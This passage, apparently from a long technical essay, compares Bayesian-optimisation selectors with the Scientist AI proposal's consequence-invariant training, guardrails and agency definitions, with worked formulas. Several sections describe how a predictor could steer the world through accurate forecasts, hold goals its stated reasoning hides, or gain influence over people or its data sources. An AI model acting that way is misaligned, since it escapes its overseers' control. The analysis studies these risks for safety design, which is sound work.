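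The split between model and selector therefore cannot serve as the line between predictor and agent. A separate selector that receives a GP's complete posterior can in principle plan as far ahead as any joint model, and the two designs could make identical choices on every problem. The same is true of the Predictor and the Scaffold in the Scientist AI proposal. Keeping them apart may keep goals out of the Predictor, but it does not limit how far the combined system can plan. The reason to prefer a split design, as in other software, is that developers can test, replace or freeze one part without changing the other.

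### Giving up a trial to learn something

Expected improvement, a simple, standard formula in Bayesian optimisation, measures the expected gain from the next trial. A selector that maximises it is maximising an expected utility, and would count as an agent if that were enough. A stricter test is whether the selector accepts a worse result now to get a better one later.

Volpp and colleagues designed two families of one-dimensional functions to look for this behaviour in MetaBO. The simpler one, Rhino-2, has the formula

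f(x) = h exp(−(x − 0.2)² / (2 × 0.1²)) + 2 exp(−(x − h)² / (2 × 0.01²)) − 1

where h varies at random between 0.6 and 0.9. The first term is a wide bump at x = 0.2, and h is its height. The second term is a very narrow peak, and h is its location. Away from both, the function is close to −1.

A trial at x = 0.2 returns about h − 1, which shows where the peak is. If h is 0.75, the trial returns about −0.25, so the peak must be at x = 0.75, and a second trial there returns about 1.0. The trained selector made its first trial near 0.2 and then found the peak very efficiently. In the other family, Rhino-1, a wide bump and a narrow peak shift together, a fixed distance apart, and MetaBO again started where the wide bumps overlap.

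On Rhino-2, a selector that knew this family of functions and maximised only the next outcome would start at 0.2, as MetaBO does. By the formula, a trial at 0.2 returns −0.25 on average, since h averages 0.75. A guess somewhere in the peak's range returns only about −0.83 on average, because the peak is so narrow that most guesses miss it. Volpp and colleagues call MetaBO's first trial non-greedy because the optimum is never at 0.2, but the trial gives up only a small chance of hitting the peak immediately.

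Turning the bump into a dip would give a better test of planning. If the height of the first term were h − 1 instead of h, a trial at 0.2 would return h − 2, or −1.25 on average. With slightly noisy measurements, so that the dip could not be measured from a distance, a selector that planned only one trial ahead would start with a guess in the peak's range, while one that planned two trials ahead would still start at 0.2. MetaBO starts more slowly than TAF on the benchmark functions, but this is only weak evidence of planning because a worse start can have other causes.

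The second trial on Rhino-2 is in some ways more remarkable than the first, because the first trial's outcome reaches MetaBO's network only through the posterior mean.

With a prior mean of zero, a single trial sets the posterior mean at every other input to the outcome times the correlation. Suppose the trial is at 0.2 and the kernel gives 0.2 and 0.75 a correlation of 0.2. An outcome of −0.25 then sets the mean at 0.75 to −0.05, while an outcome of −0.15 sets it to −0.03. A network that has learned which mean goes with which location can give 0.75 a high score when the mean there is −0.05 and a low one when it is −0.03. This explanation is inferred from the network's inputs, and Volpp and colleagues did not measure it. It also requires a kernel that gives distant inputs a noticeable correlation. If it is right, a selector with few inputs can get more information from them than the list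 of inputs suggests.

### A long horizon in a single score

A selector can score candidates one at a time and still plan over a whole run, as a problem from economics called Pandora's box shows. A player faces several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known distribution for the prize inside. The player can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize found.

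Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe a case with one open box worth 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The expected improvement over 10, less the cost, is ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 for box 1 and ⅕ × 8 − 1 = 0.6 for box 2. A rule that looks one step ahead therefore opens box 1 first, and opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty. This plan is worth 11.3 on average, compared with 11.4 for opening the boxes in the opposite order.

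The Gittins index finds the better order without searching through possible sequences. For each box, it asks how large a guaranteed prize would have to be before opening the box stopped being worthwhile. This value g is the solution of

E[max(v − g, 0)] = c

where v is the unknown prize and c is the cost. For box 1, ½ × (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12. For box 2, ⅕ × (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The player always opens the box with the highest index and stops once the best prize found is at least as large as every remaining index. Weitzman proved in 1979 that this policy is optimal for any number of boxes, provided that their prizes are independent. Each index depends on one box alone, so a score computed separately for each candidate can produce the best possible plan for the whole game. The one-step rule loses only 0.1 in this example, but Scully and Terenin cite other cases in which the loss is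 arbitrarily large.

If each trial has a cost and the experimenter can stop at any time, Bayesian optimisation is the Pandora's box problem with inputs as boxes, except that the outcomes are correlated. Opening one box changes what the others are likely to contain, so the proof that the index is optimal no longer holds. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index anyway, computing it for every candidate after each trial from the GP's current mean and standard deviation. The index therefore reflects what past trials revealed about other inputs, but not what the next trial will reveal about them.

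In the earlier example, candidates A and B have means of 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and the best result so far is 1.0. If a trial costs 0.05, A's index is about 0.98 and B's is about 1.25. Only B's index exceeds the best result, so only B is worth trying. If the cost rises above B's expected improvement of 0.115, B's index also falls below 1.0 and the experimenter should stop.

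Expected improvement and the Gittins index are both exact solutions to simplified problems. The problem behind expected improvement ends after one more trial. The one behind the index lasts for the whole run but has no correlations between outcomes not yet observed. Xie and colleagues show that the index resembles expected improvement when trials are expensive. When they are cheap, it approaches

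μ(x) + σ(x) √(2 log(σ(x) / c))

which has the form of an upper confidence bound whose κ depends on the candidate's uncertainty and cost. Nobody could tell from such a formula whether its inventor had been thinking about one trial or a hundred.

Planning further ahead does not always help in practice either. On random functions with 16 inputs, Xie and colleagues found that both the index and expected improvement clearly outperformed a method that explicitly simulates several trials ahead. With 32 inputs and equal costs, no method did better than random search. They also tested three more realistic problems. The index matched or beat the other methods at pest control and at landing a simulated spacecraft, but it did poorly on a problem with a robot pushing objects, where expected improvement did best.

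A planning horizon can be anything from one trial to the whole budget, and there is no obvious length at which a selector becomes an agent. If the threshold were two trials, a player who follows Weitzman's formula would count as an agent and one who follows expected improvement would not, though both look up a score for each box and open the one with the highest. The horizon can also change without any change to the design. Training MetaBO with a discount factor of zero would reward only the next result, and the same network with the same inputs would become a one-trial selector.

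A selector whose choices depend on the remaining budget isn't necessarily planning. Unlike expected improvement, a selector that plans should sometimes change its choice as the budget runs down. But the upper confidence bound with Srinivas and colleagues' schedule for κ also changes during a run, and it does no planning.

### Good outcomes or good information

The last criterion that might separate predictors from agents is what the selector tries to achieve. Hsieh et al. and Hung et al. both distinguish acquisition functions that maximise improvement from those that maximise information. When there are several objectives, some information-based rules choose the trial that most reduces uncertainty about which inputs are best, while others reduce uncertainty about the best achievable outcomes.

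A selector that only gathers information sounds more like a scientific instrument than an agent, and the Scientist AI proposal relies on a similar intuition. How different it is depends on what the information is about. If the aim is to learn the whole function, the information expected from one noisy trial with a GP is

½ ln(1 + σ²(x) / s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. With s = 0.1, candidate A scores 0.35 and candidate B scores 1.63. The predicted mean has no influence, so B would keep its score even if its mean fell from 0.8 to −10. Expected improvement would then drop B at once.

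If the aim is to learn where the best input lies, the predicted means matter again. A candidate with a mean of −10 is almost certainly not the best, so a trial there would reveal next to nothing about the optimum. Such a rule selects trials for information, but people chose that information because it helps find high outcomes. Much of the apparent difference in aim is therefore a difference in how directly the rule serves the same goal.

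On Rhino-2, a selector rewarded for information and one rewarded for outcomes would both try the input 0.2 first. By the second trial, h is known, and so is the whole function. The selector rewarded for outcomes then tries the peak and gets 1.0. The selector rewarded for information has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer the peak to any other input.

The theory of POMDPs makes this difference precise. *Fully Distributed Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Policies* gives the standard version, in which the reward for an action under a belief is the average of its rewards in the possible states. Suppose the peak is equally likely to be at 0.6 or at 0.9. A trial at 0.6 returns 1.0 in one case and −1.0 in the other, so its expected outcome is 0.

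Uncertainty does not average in this way. Someone who is sure that the peak is at 0.6, or sure that it is at 0.9, has an entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty) of zero. Someone who gives each location a probability of one half has an entropy of 0.69. An information reward therefore depends on the belief itself and cannot be computed by averaging a reward over the possible states of the world. Of the structural tests, this one makes the clearest mathematical distinction.

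However, seeking information and seeking high outcomes are both goals an agent can have. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train ALINE to gain information, much as Volpp and colleagues used it to train MetaBO to find high outcomes. A selector rewarded for information still chooses its actions to bring about a future in which its predictions are better. Bengio and colleagues' warning about systems that tamper with their sources of information applies to this kind of goal.

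An information reward is not automatically the safer choice in a laboratory. It gives a trial that destroys a sample the same value as a harmless one that reveals as much. An outcome reward based on simple regret has a similar gap, because it penalizes a disastrous trial no more than a disappointing one. In both cases, the reward accounts for damage only if the developer adds a penalty for it.

A selector's aim is also hard to infer from its behaviour alone. Someone with only a record of first trials on Rhino-2 could not tell whether the developers had rewarded outcomes or information, and would have to look at how they trained the selector.

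## Judging a design by what trained it

A criterion based on training history could separate selectors that behave alike. Bengio and colleagues propose one in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI. They wrote it for a network that estimates the probability of natural-language statements and do not discuss Bayesian optimisation, so applying it to optimisers takes some interpretation, and several designs are hard cases.

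### What training may use

Training starts from a prior and a fixed dataset, which together determine a posterior probability for every statement. The training loss is zero only for a network that gives exactly those probabilities. The central requirement is a ban on consequence signals. The loss, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to keep must not favour a network because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers.

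The network may still learn to predict consequences. Suppose the evidence gives a new alloy a 40 per cent chance of passing a stress test. Training should penalise the network for answering 90 per cent, but not because that answer led a factory to buy the wrong furnace. If developers later observe what the answer caused, they can add that observation to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they cannot feed it into the current one.

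Accuracy alone does not prevent a predictor from being goal-directed, as one of the paper's examples shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a line. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces, provided that probability is between 25 and 75 per cent. Suppose the predictor announces 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of position 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. Every forecast is accurate, but together they drive the marker to position 10.

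The formal version of the requirement uses symmetry to exclude such steering. If the prior treats certain future events as equally likely, such as the marker's possible paths and their mirror images, training must treat a predictor and the version with those events swapped alike. A symmetric predictor has to pull right at −5 as hard as it pulls left at 5, but the one that steers to 10 pulls right at both. A predictor that steers to 0 would still pass, because position 0 is its own mirror image.

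Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. They acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the informal ban is an open question.

### Why a missing signal should matter

The safety argument concerns harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors. One example is a chatbot that gradually damages its users' mental health while a predictor screens its replies. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users for this to happen. Suppose 1 per cent of networks with about the same loss make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

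Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors can share a cause. For example, a network that treats any friendly-sounding reply as trustworthy could make thousands of the required errors because of that one flaw.

Under the theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Rewarding networks for their effects on the world would be an obvious way to make C enormous, which is why the ban matters. Without such rewards, training could still favour dangerous networks, but only through accidental correlations with something it measures.

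Nobody can compute R or C directly. Finding many dangerous networks with similar losses would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove that claim. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data.

For a laboratory, the argument's most important limit is that it does not cover accidents that a single bad trial can cause, since these need no coordination between errors. An optimiser that meets the training requirement is less likely to have hidden aims, but its next experiment may still be dangerous.

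### The rules for the Predictor and the Scaffold

The ban applies to the Predictor. It can answer a question directly or first use a second trained component, the Explainer, to propose intermediate statements that might explain the evidence. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement and averages over several explanations. The developer can inspect the statements as a record of the reasoning.

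The Scaffold may use predicted consequences because it is the part meant to make choices. Its rule requires explicit, audited criteria for every selection made outside the Predictor, including whether to release an answer and which acceptable candidate to use. Bengio and colleagues' examples of such criteria include accuracy on fixed data and a lower predicted probability of harm.

One such criterion is the guardrail, which blocks an action if the predicted harm from acting exceeds the predicted harm from holding back by more than a set threshold. Anyone can read, question and change that threshold. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of damage to a reactor at 1 per cent without a proposed trial and 2 per cent with it. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of about 0.70. If the threshold is 0.5, the Scaffold would block the trial.

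As Bengio and colleagues say, a system can therefore be an agent even if its Predictor is not. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *The Scientist AI* that the trained system has no drive to seek new experiments. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not seek data to decide between them. Any preference for gathering data has to come from people or from the Scaffold.

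The 2026 paper briefly considers a trained component that selects tools, such as database searches or simulations. A call should count as successful if it improves the Predictor's accuracy, and the calls must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If an experiment is treated as a tool call, ALINE comes close to this design, because its selector is rewarded for better estimates. But the reward gradient also changes layers that ALINE's predictions depend on, so selection and prediction are not trained separately. A real experiment can also use up materials or injure someone, which a database search normally cannot.

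### Fixed rules over different surrogates

A GP with expected improvement meets both requirements. The GP's predictions follow from its kernel and the data, and expected improvement is an explicit formula. The loop feeds the results of chosen trials back into the GP, and many programs also refit the kernel after each trial. This is acceptable if one treats each refit as a new training run on a larger dataset. If the GP predicted 0.8 and the trial returned 0.2, refitting adjusts the kernel to fit the 0.2 better, and does not favour kernels that lead to higher outcomes.

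NP-EI also passes because its network learns only to predict. PFNs4BO is a less clear case. Its network also learns only to predict, but Müller and colleagues chose its prior's settings by how well complete optimisation runs performed. This breaks the strict rule, because Bengio and colleagues want the prior to depend only on what is likely to be true. Choosing the settings by predictive accuracy on held-out data would fix this.

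Picking the best of 32 settings is a small breach of the ban because it conveys at most five bits of information about results: five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 32 options. Reinforcement learning uses results to adjust the weights repeatedly. Read literally, the ban applies equally to both, although the concern behind it is much stronger for reinforcement learning.

Iwata's kernel shows why an auditor has to check the surrogate as well as the selector. The acquisition function is a fixed formula that anyone can check, but the surrogate violates the ban because it was trained with rewards. If that training inflated the surrogate's uncertainties so that the rule explores more, the formula would look normal even though part of the learned preference was in the predictions. Blocking the gradient at the surrogate would restore compliance, but the reward would then train nothing,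 since the formula is fixed.

NAP, ALINE and TAMO fail the same test because rewards change layers they use for prediction. PreNAP's frozen predictor passes, but its selector fails because it was trained with rewards and nobody can read its criterion.

How to judge Song and colleagues' weighted classifier depends on what its output is taken to mean. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a classifier trained with the ordinary log-likelihood has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class double weight has a preference. Song and colleagues weight each successful trial by its margin over the threshold. In the earlier example, an input beat the threshold half the time, yet the best classifier output was 1/6. As a probability of success, 1/6 is wrong because it is biased by the size of the gains, but the corresponding odds, 0.2, correctly estimate the average margin. The classifier can therefore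 count as an honest predictor of margins if its developers label its output that way and leave the choice of experiment to separate code.

### Whether simulated consequences count

Volpp and colleagues trained MetaBO for its hyperparameter test on tables of results that others had already computed. Nothing the selector did during training could change an entry, start an experiment or affect a person. Bengio and colleagues describe consequence-invariant training as depending on "the fixed dataset and prior alone", and MetaBO's training arguably fits that description. But it also rewards the selector for what its simulated choices achieve, which the ban seems to forbid.

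The ban should govern because it explicitly covers predicted consequences, and the stored tables serve as predictions. Developers reward good choices on old datasets because they expect the same policy to make good choices on new ones. Fornasiere and colleagues also rule out training objectives that optimise anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning", and a table of stored results is a very simple model of the world.

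If fixed data were enough to meet the criterion, almost any reinforcement learning in a simulator would pass, since a developer can fix the simulator's code and random numbers in advance, and the criterion would no longer serve its purpose. MetaBO's success on the real pendulum shows that aims learned in simulation can carry over to the real world.

An accuracy loss also helps to forecast how well a network will do after deployment, so the ban needs a criterion that separates accuracy losses from the losses it prohibits. Suppose a table lists an outcome of 0.9 for setting 1 and 0.4 for setting 2. A predictor gets a perfect score by reporting both numbers, without favouring either setting. A selector trained on regret scores higher only by choosing setting 1. During training, the selector's answer determines which outcome it receives, whereas the predictor's answer is compared with outcomes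 it does not change.

The formal symmetry swaps only future events, and the stored results are in the past. An objective computed entirely from those results would stay the same under every swap, however strongly it rewarded high outcomes. Taken literally, the formal version would therefore allow MetaBO's training, which the informal ban excludes. This difference results from the gap that Bengio and colleagues leave open between the two versions.

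Training on tables of simulated consequences can give a selector an aim, but it limits the methods the selector can learn for achieving it. A table contains no operator to persuade and no sensor to tamper with, so training cannot reward persuasion or tampering. A selector trained through deployment in a working laboratory might find such harmful methods by trial and error.

A rewarded selector differs least from a classifier trained to identify the best candidate, as in IQS-BO. In the earlier example, three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the best. If only one trial remains, a classifier does best by reporting those probabilities, whereas a policy that earns 1 for picking the best candidate and 0 otherwise does best by always picking the first, for an average reward of 0.6. Picking at random with the classifier's probabilities would earn an average of only 0.6²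 + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

If the program always takes the classifier's top candidate, both systems will run the same trial. They still differ under the criterion, because the classifier outputs a calibrated estimate and the instruction to take the highest is in readable code. A developer could change that instruction to avoid expensive candidates without retraining the classifier. In the rewarded policy, the estimate and the preference are mixed in the weights. In longer runs the two systems may also choose different trials, because only the reward depends on later trials.

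### A network that copies a formula

Suppose a developer computes expected improvement for a million candidates and trains a network to reproduce the values. The network complies with the ban, even though the formula uses predicted outcomes. The loss penalises an error on a poor candidate as much as the same error on a good one, and it doesn't depend on how any chosen trial turned out. Müller and colleagues' network for predicting the knowledge gradient is similar.

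The Scaffold's rule is the difficulty, because nobody can read the criterion from the network's weights. A sensible arrangement is to have the network predict the formula's value and ordinary code pick the highest-scoring candidate to try. The stated criterion is then still expected improvement, and an auditor can check the network's prediction for any candidate by recomputing the formula.

That check should focus on the candidates the program selects. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true expected improvement of 0.10, and the network's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 0.132 on average, so the selected candidate's score will be almost a third too high. This happens even though the network isn't biased toward any candidate, because choosing the highest score favors candidates with large positive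 errors.

FunBO's search, by contrast, keeps programs because they produced good optimisation runs, so consequences shaped them from the start, but the result is a few lines of code. The ban on consequence signals applies to the Predictor, and the Scaffold's rule requires explicit, audited criteria but doesn't specify how people found them. A FunBO program could therefore pass after a proper audit, which ought to catch the line that disabled half of the candidate list. A network that imitates that program would also satisfy the ban, even though its target came from a search for good results.

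### An imitator and its sources

OptFormer learns to predict what recorded optimisers did next, and its own training also complies with the ban. Its loss rewards a correct prediction equally whether the predicted move was good or bad. But the optimisers that produced the records were searching for high outcomes, so a criterion that covered only the last training run would leave out the source of the goal.

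The Scientist AI proposal has a separate safeguard against this, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. Before training, a process labels every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computations. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement but leaves open whether the product is safe.

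Each such claim must also appear among the possible explanations the Predictor considers during training, so the Predictor has to learn to estimate whether the product is safe as well as what companies say about their products. Users then ask whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose words it has learned to predict.

In optimisation, contextualised data would separate three things that OptFormer's records combine. One entry might record that an optimiser proposed a learning rate of 0.01 on trial 12, and another that the trial reached an accuracy of 0.91. The claim that 0.01 is the best learning rate would be a separate hypothesis. Users could then ask which setting is best instead of which setting the optimiser would try next.

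Proposals, however, are harder to contextualise than claims. A company's claim that its product is safe is either true or false, but an optimiser may propose a trial because the predicted result is good or only to explore, so it is unclear what claim the proposal represents. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they do not cover this case.

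Contextualisation also does not remove the ability to imitate. Bengio and colleagues argue that suitable questions could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from their Predictor. A Scaffold could likewise use the Predictor to predict what a known optimiser would do, and then do it. The decision to follow that optimiser would be explicit, but an audit would have to include the optimiser's goals.

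### A selection rule with nothing left to choose

Even an honest predictor may have to choose between equally accurate answers if people react to what it announces. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. If the predictor announces 10 per cent, they don't invest, and 10 per cent turns out to be correct. If it announces 90 per cent, they invest, and that makes 90 per cent correct. Announcing 80 per cent would also be correct, though any small deviation from it grows.

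Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, which might prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom in how it picks an answer. The proposed rule removes that freedom by reporting a set of probabilities.

Let f(C) be the probability of success if the predictor announces the set C. People who receive C may narrow it to any smaller set C′ and act on that, so Heitzig collects all the results:

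F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A set C is self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that every way of acting on the answer leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C could come about. There may be many such sets, and the rule picks the smallest, which is contained in all the others. This smallest set exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, because enlarging C can only add results to F(C).

The calculation starts from the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. In Heitzig's example, a refusal leads to a 40 per cent chance of success. Announcing 40 per cent would lower the chance to about 31 per cent, announcing 31 per cent would lower it to about 23 per cent, and so on down to 10 per cent. If the answer has to be an unbroken range, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing one of the values in it, the answer is 10 to 40 per cent.

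This range leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, which are also self-consistent. Heitzig's second version must include every self-consistent single answer, and it gives 10 to 90 per cent. People still have to choose between the two versions and decide which kinds of set to allow, but they can do both before the system sees any question. Two practical problems remain. The Scaffold normally has to release one answer rather than a set, and the predictor has to estimate reactions to many announcements that nobody will ever make.

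Most laboratory optimisation does not need this rule. An alloy's strength, for example, does not depend on what the surrogate predicts, so f is constant and the set contains only the ordinary prediction. The rule could matter if technicians took more care over trials with promising predictions.

Heitzig's rule also cannot replace an acquisition function, because it avoids preferring one outcome to another, and finding a good input requires such a preference. Developers can still adopt the practice of fixing the rule in advance and leaving no choice to trained weights. For example, they can specify that if two candidates have the same expected improvement, the cheaper one is tested first.

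### Objections to the criterion

One objection is that a good enough predictor might try to change the world to make it easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current training run uses a fixed dataset, so the predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argued that training on fixed data is still dangerous, because a very capable system could work out how to influence the data without any practice. Another commenter was unconvinced, because the first had not offered a theorem showing that such systems would tend to seek influence or addressed an earlier objection.

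The exchange matters for optimisers because their data grow with every trial. Refitting one surrogate after each trial creates no reward for influence, but a laboratory does create one if it runs several surrogates for a year and keeps the one that found the best materials. If that surrogate did well because its forecasts made technicians more careful, the laboratory would be selecting it for its influence on people.

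*Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a different problem, which is that several policies can fit the same historical dataset equally well and then behave differently on new inputs. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in theory by defining the loss over every question in a fixed family, including questions about the effects of releasing an answer, so only one set of answers has zero loss. They also require training to give real weight to questions about harm. In practice, training covers only some of the questions, so the network only approximates the zero-loss answers, and the argument again depends on dangerous networks being rare.

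A related worry is that a network might have a goal that its stated reasoning does not reveal. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* gives the same reply, that predictors with their own goals are an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned. The 2026 paper says the design solves this problem only in part, because a network may hold information that it cannot put into words.

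Others object that a system that only predicts would lose out to competitors that act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold can search, run tools and gather data while the Predictor stays neutral. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio went further and said the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper does not establish this, since it leaves such agents to future work.

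The objection most relevant to optimisers appeared in an online discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues. A commenter imagined a network that classifies chess moves by quality. Playing its top-rated move would turn it into a chess player without changing anything inside the network. IQS-BO is a working example, because its network estimates which candidate is best and a line of code runs the trial.

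The commenter is right that training history cannot show whether the whole system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues make the narrower claim that their training keeps unintended goals out of the Predictor. This can be true of the chess classifier even if the program around it is trying to win.

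## Judging a design by definitions of an agent

Several researchers have defined agents by what a system does, or by what it would do if circumstances changed, instead of by how developers trained it. The published experiments with these definitions use small grid worlds, not Bayesian optimisers, so one has to work out from the definitions whether an optimiser counts as an agent.

### Agency in degrees

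In 2025 Bengio and colleagues defined agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can change. Intelligence includes knowledge and reasoning. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are.

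In that extreme case, losing one factor is enough to prevent action. Partial reductions are harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing a system's knowledge, limiting its actions or shortening its planning horizon, but they use no equations, so we can't calculate how much agency each step removes.

Expected improvement and MetaBO have the same affordances if they choose from the same candidates. Neither has any knowledge beyond one kind of experiment, though MetaBO has learned more about the family of functions it trained on. MetaBO can also learn to plan beyond the next trial. Both have very little agency by this definition, though MetaBO has slightly more.

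Affordances depend on both the selector and how people connect it. A MetaBO network cannot harm anything while it searches a stored table, but the same network could damage a reactor once a program carries out its choices. This makes affordances awkward to use in defining what a system is, but it lets a laboratory limit a network without understanding what it has learned. Removing every candidate above 200 °C from the list, for example, limits the network as much as it would limit a formula.

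More recent work also treats agency as a matter of degree. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says so explicitly, and adds that measuring a system's goals would require precise mathematical definitions of "goal" and "belief". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects criteria and scales, including a scale from Chiappetta and Mahari's test of intentionality. The lowest level of that scale is purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. Expected improvement and MetaBO's frozen network both seem to belong there because they only convert predictions into scores. The test also checks whether a goal remains stable under ambiguity and attempts at redirection, which suits a chatbot better than a selector that takes no instructions.

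### Whether the policy would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped with probability 0.75, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would choose left.

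A second check excludes things that respond to a change for some other reason. The experimenter cuts every link from the decision to its effects and then moves the cheese again. An agent should no longer respond, because its choice can't help it reach the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

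Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change from repeated trials, and they examine its policy after the learning has settled. One can also treat a complete optimisation run as the learning and the input reported at the end as the decision. If the best setting of a machine moves from 0.8 to 0.3, a new run of a GP with expected improvement will usually end near 0.3. Whether the design counts as an agent therefore depends on what one counts as the system.

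| What counts as the system | GP with expected improvement | GP with MetaBO |
|---|---|---|
| The selector alone, with its formula or weights fixed | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| The selector and the process that produced it | Agent: people would have written a different rule | Agent: training would have produced different weights |
| The whole loop over a complete run | Agent: it would report a different input | Agent, if the change stays within the training range |

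The design process behind expected improvement is easy to trace to the assumption that the experimenter must report an input she has tried. If she could report any input, the same reasoning would lead to the knowledge gradient. Over a complete run, expected improvement may have a better claim to be an agent than MetaBO, because MetaBO failed on pendula far outside its training range.

MetaBO's training process counts as an agent even though it never interacted with the real pendulum. Volpp and colleagues based their simulation on the masses and lengths they had measured, so a different pendulum would have led to a different network. Kenton and colleagues found a similar dependence in a proposed recommender system. The system was meant to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model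 to records of how people react to recommendations, a change in those reactions changes the model and therefore the system's recommendations. The system's influence on users can then still be goal-directed.

The paper's closest parallel to a hybrid optimiser is actor-critic learning. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Training adjusts the critic to minimise (R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y the predicted one. The method identifies two agents, a critic whose goal is accuracy and an actor whose goal is a high prediction. Leaving the critic's internal variables out of the model makes the same system appear as a single agent that seeks reward. Someone who modelled only the critic as making decisions would wrongly conclude that the system does not try to influence the reward.

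A surrogate plays the critic's role when the program tries the candidate with the highest predicted mean, so this definition counts the surrogate, together with its training process, as an agent whose goal is accuracy. It treats seeking accuracy and seeking good outcomes as the goals of two different agents. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for consequence-invariant training uses the same difference to distinguish a predictor from an agent.

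To apply the method in *Discovering Agents*, a modeller must label some variables as mechanisms, the rules that determine how other variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the method finds an agent in one diagram of a mouse problem but none in an equivalent diagram without those labels.

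Kenton and colleagues make the labels less arbitrary by distinguishing two kinds of change in repeated trials. A change to a mechanism lasts through every repetition, so the system can learn from it, whereas an ordinary change affects one repetition after the learning has finished. In a laboratory, recalibrating a machine before a run would be a change to a mechanism, but a single faulty reading would not. They acknowledge that the result still depends on which variables the modeller includes.

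### How well a goal predicts the choices

MacDermott and colleagues give a number for how goal-directed a system is, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a stated goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

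For a single choice among n options, the calculation starts with the expected utility U(a) of each option a, which expresses how well it serves the goal. The goal then predicts each option with probability

p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over all options b. The number β stands for competence. At zero, the prediction is random choice, and as β grows, it concentrates on the best option. MEG is the average of

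ln p(chosen option) − ln(1/n)

with β set to the value that predicts the system's choices best. This allows a clumsy agent to count as goal-directed. For example, a mouse that can see the cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores ln 2, or 0.69.

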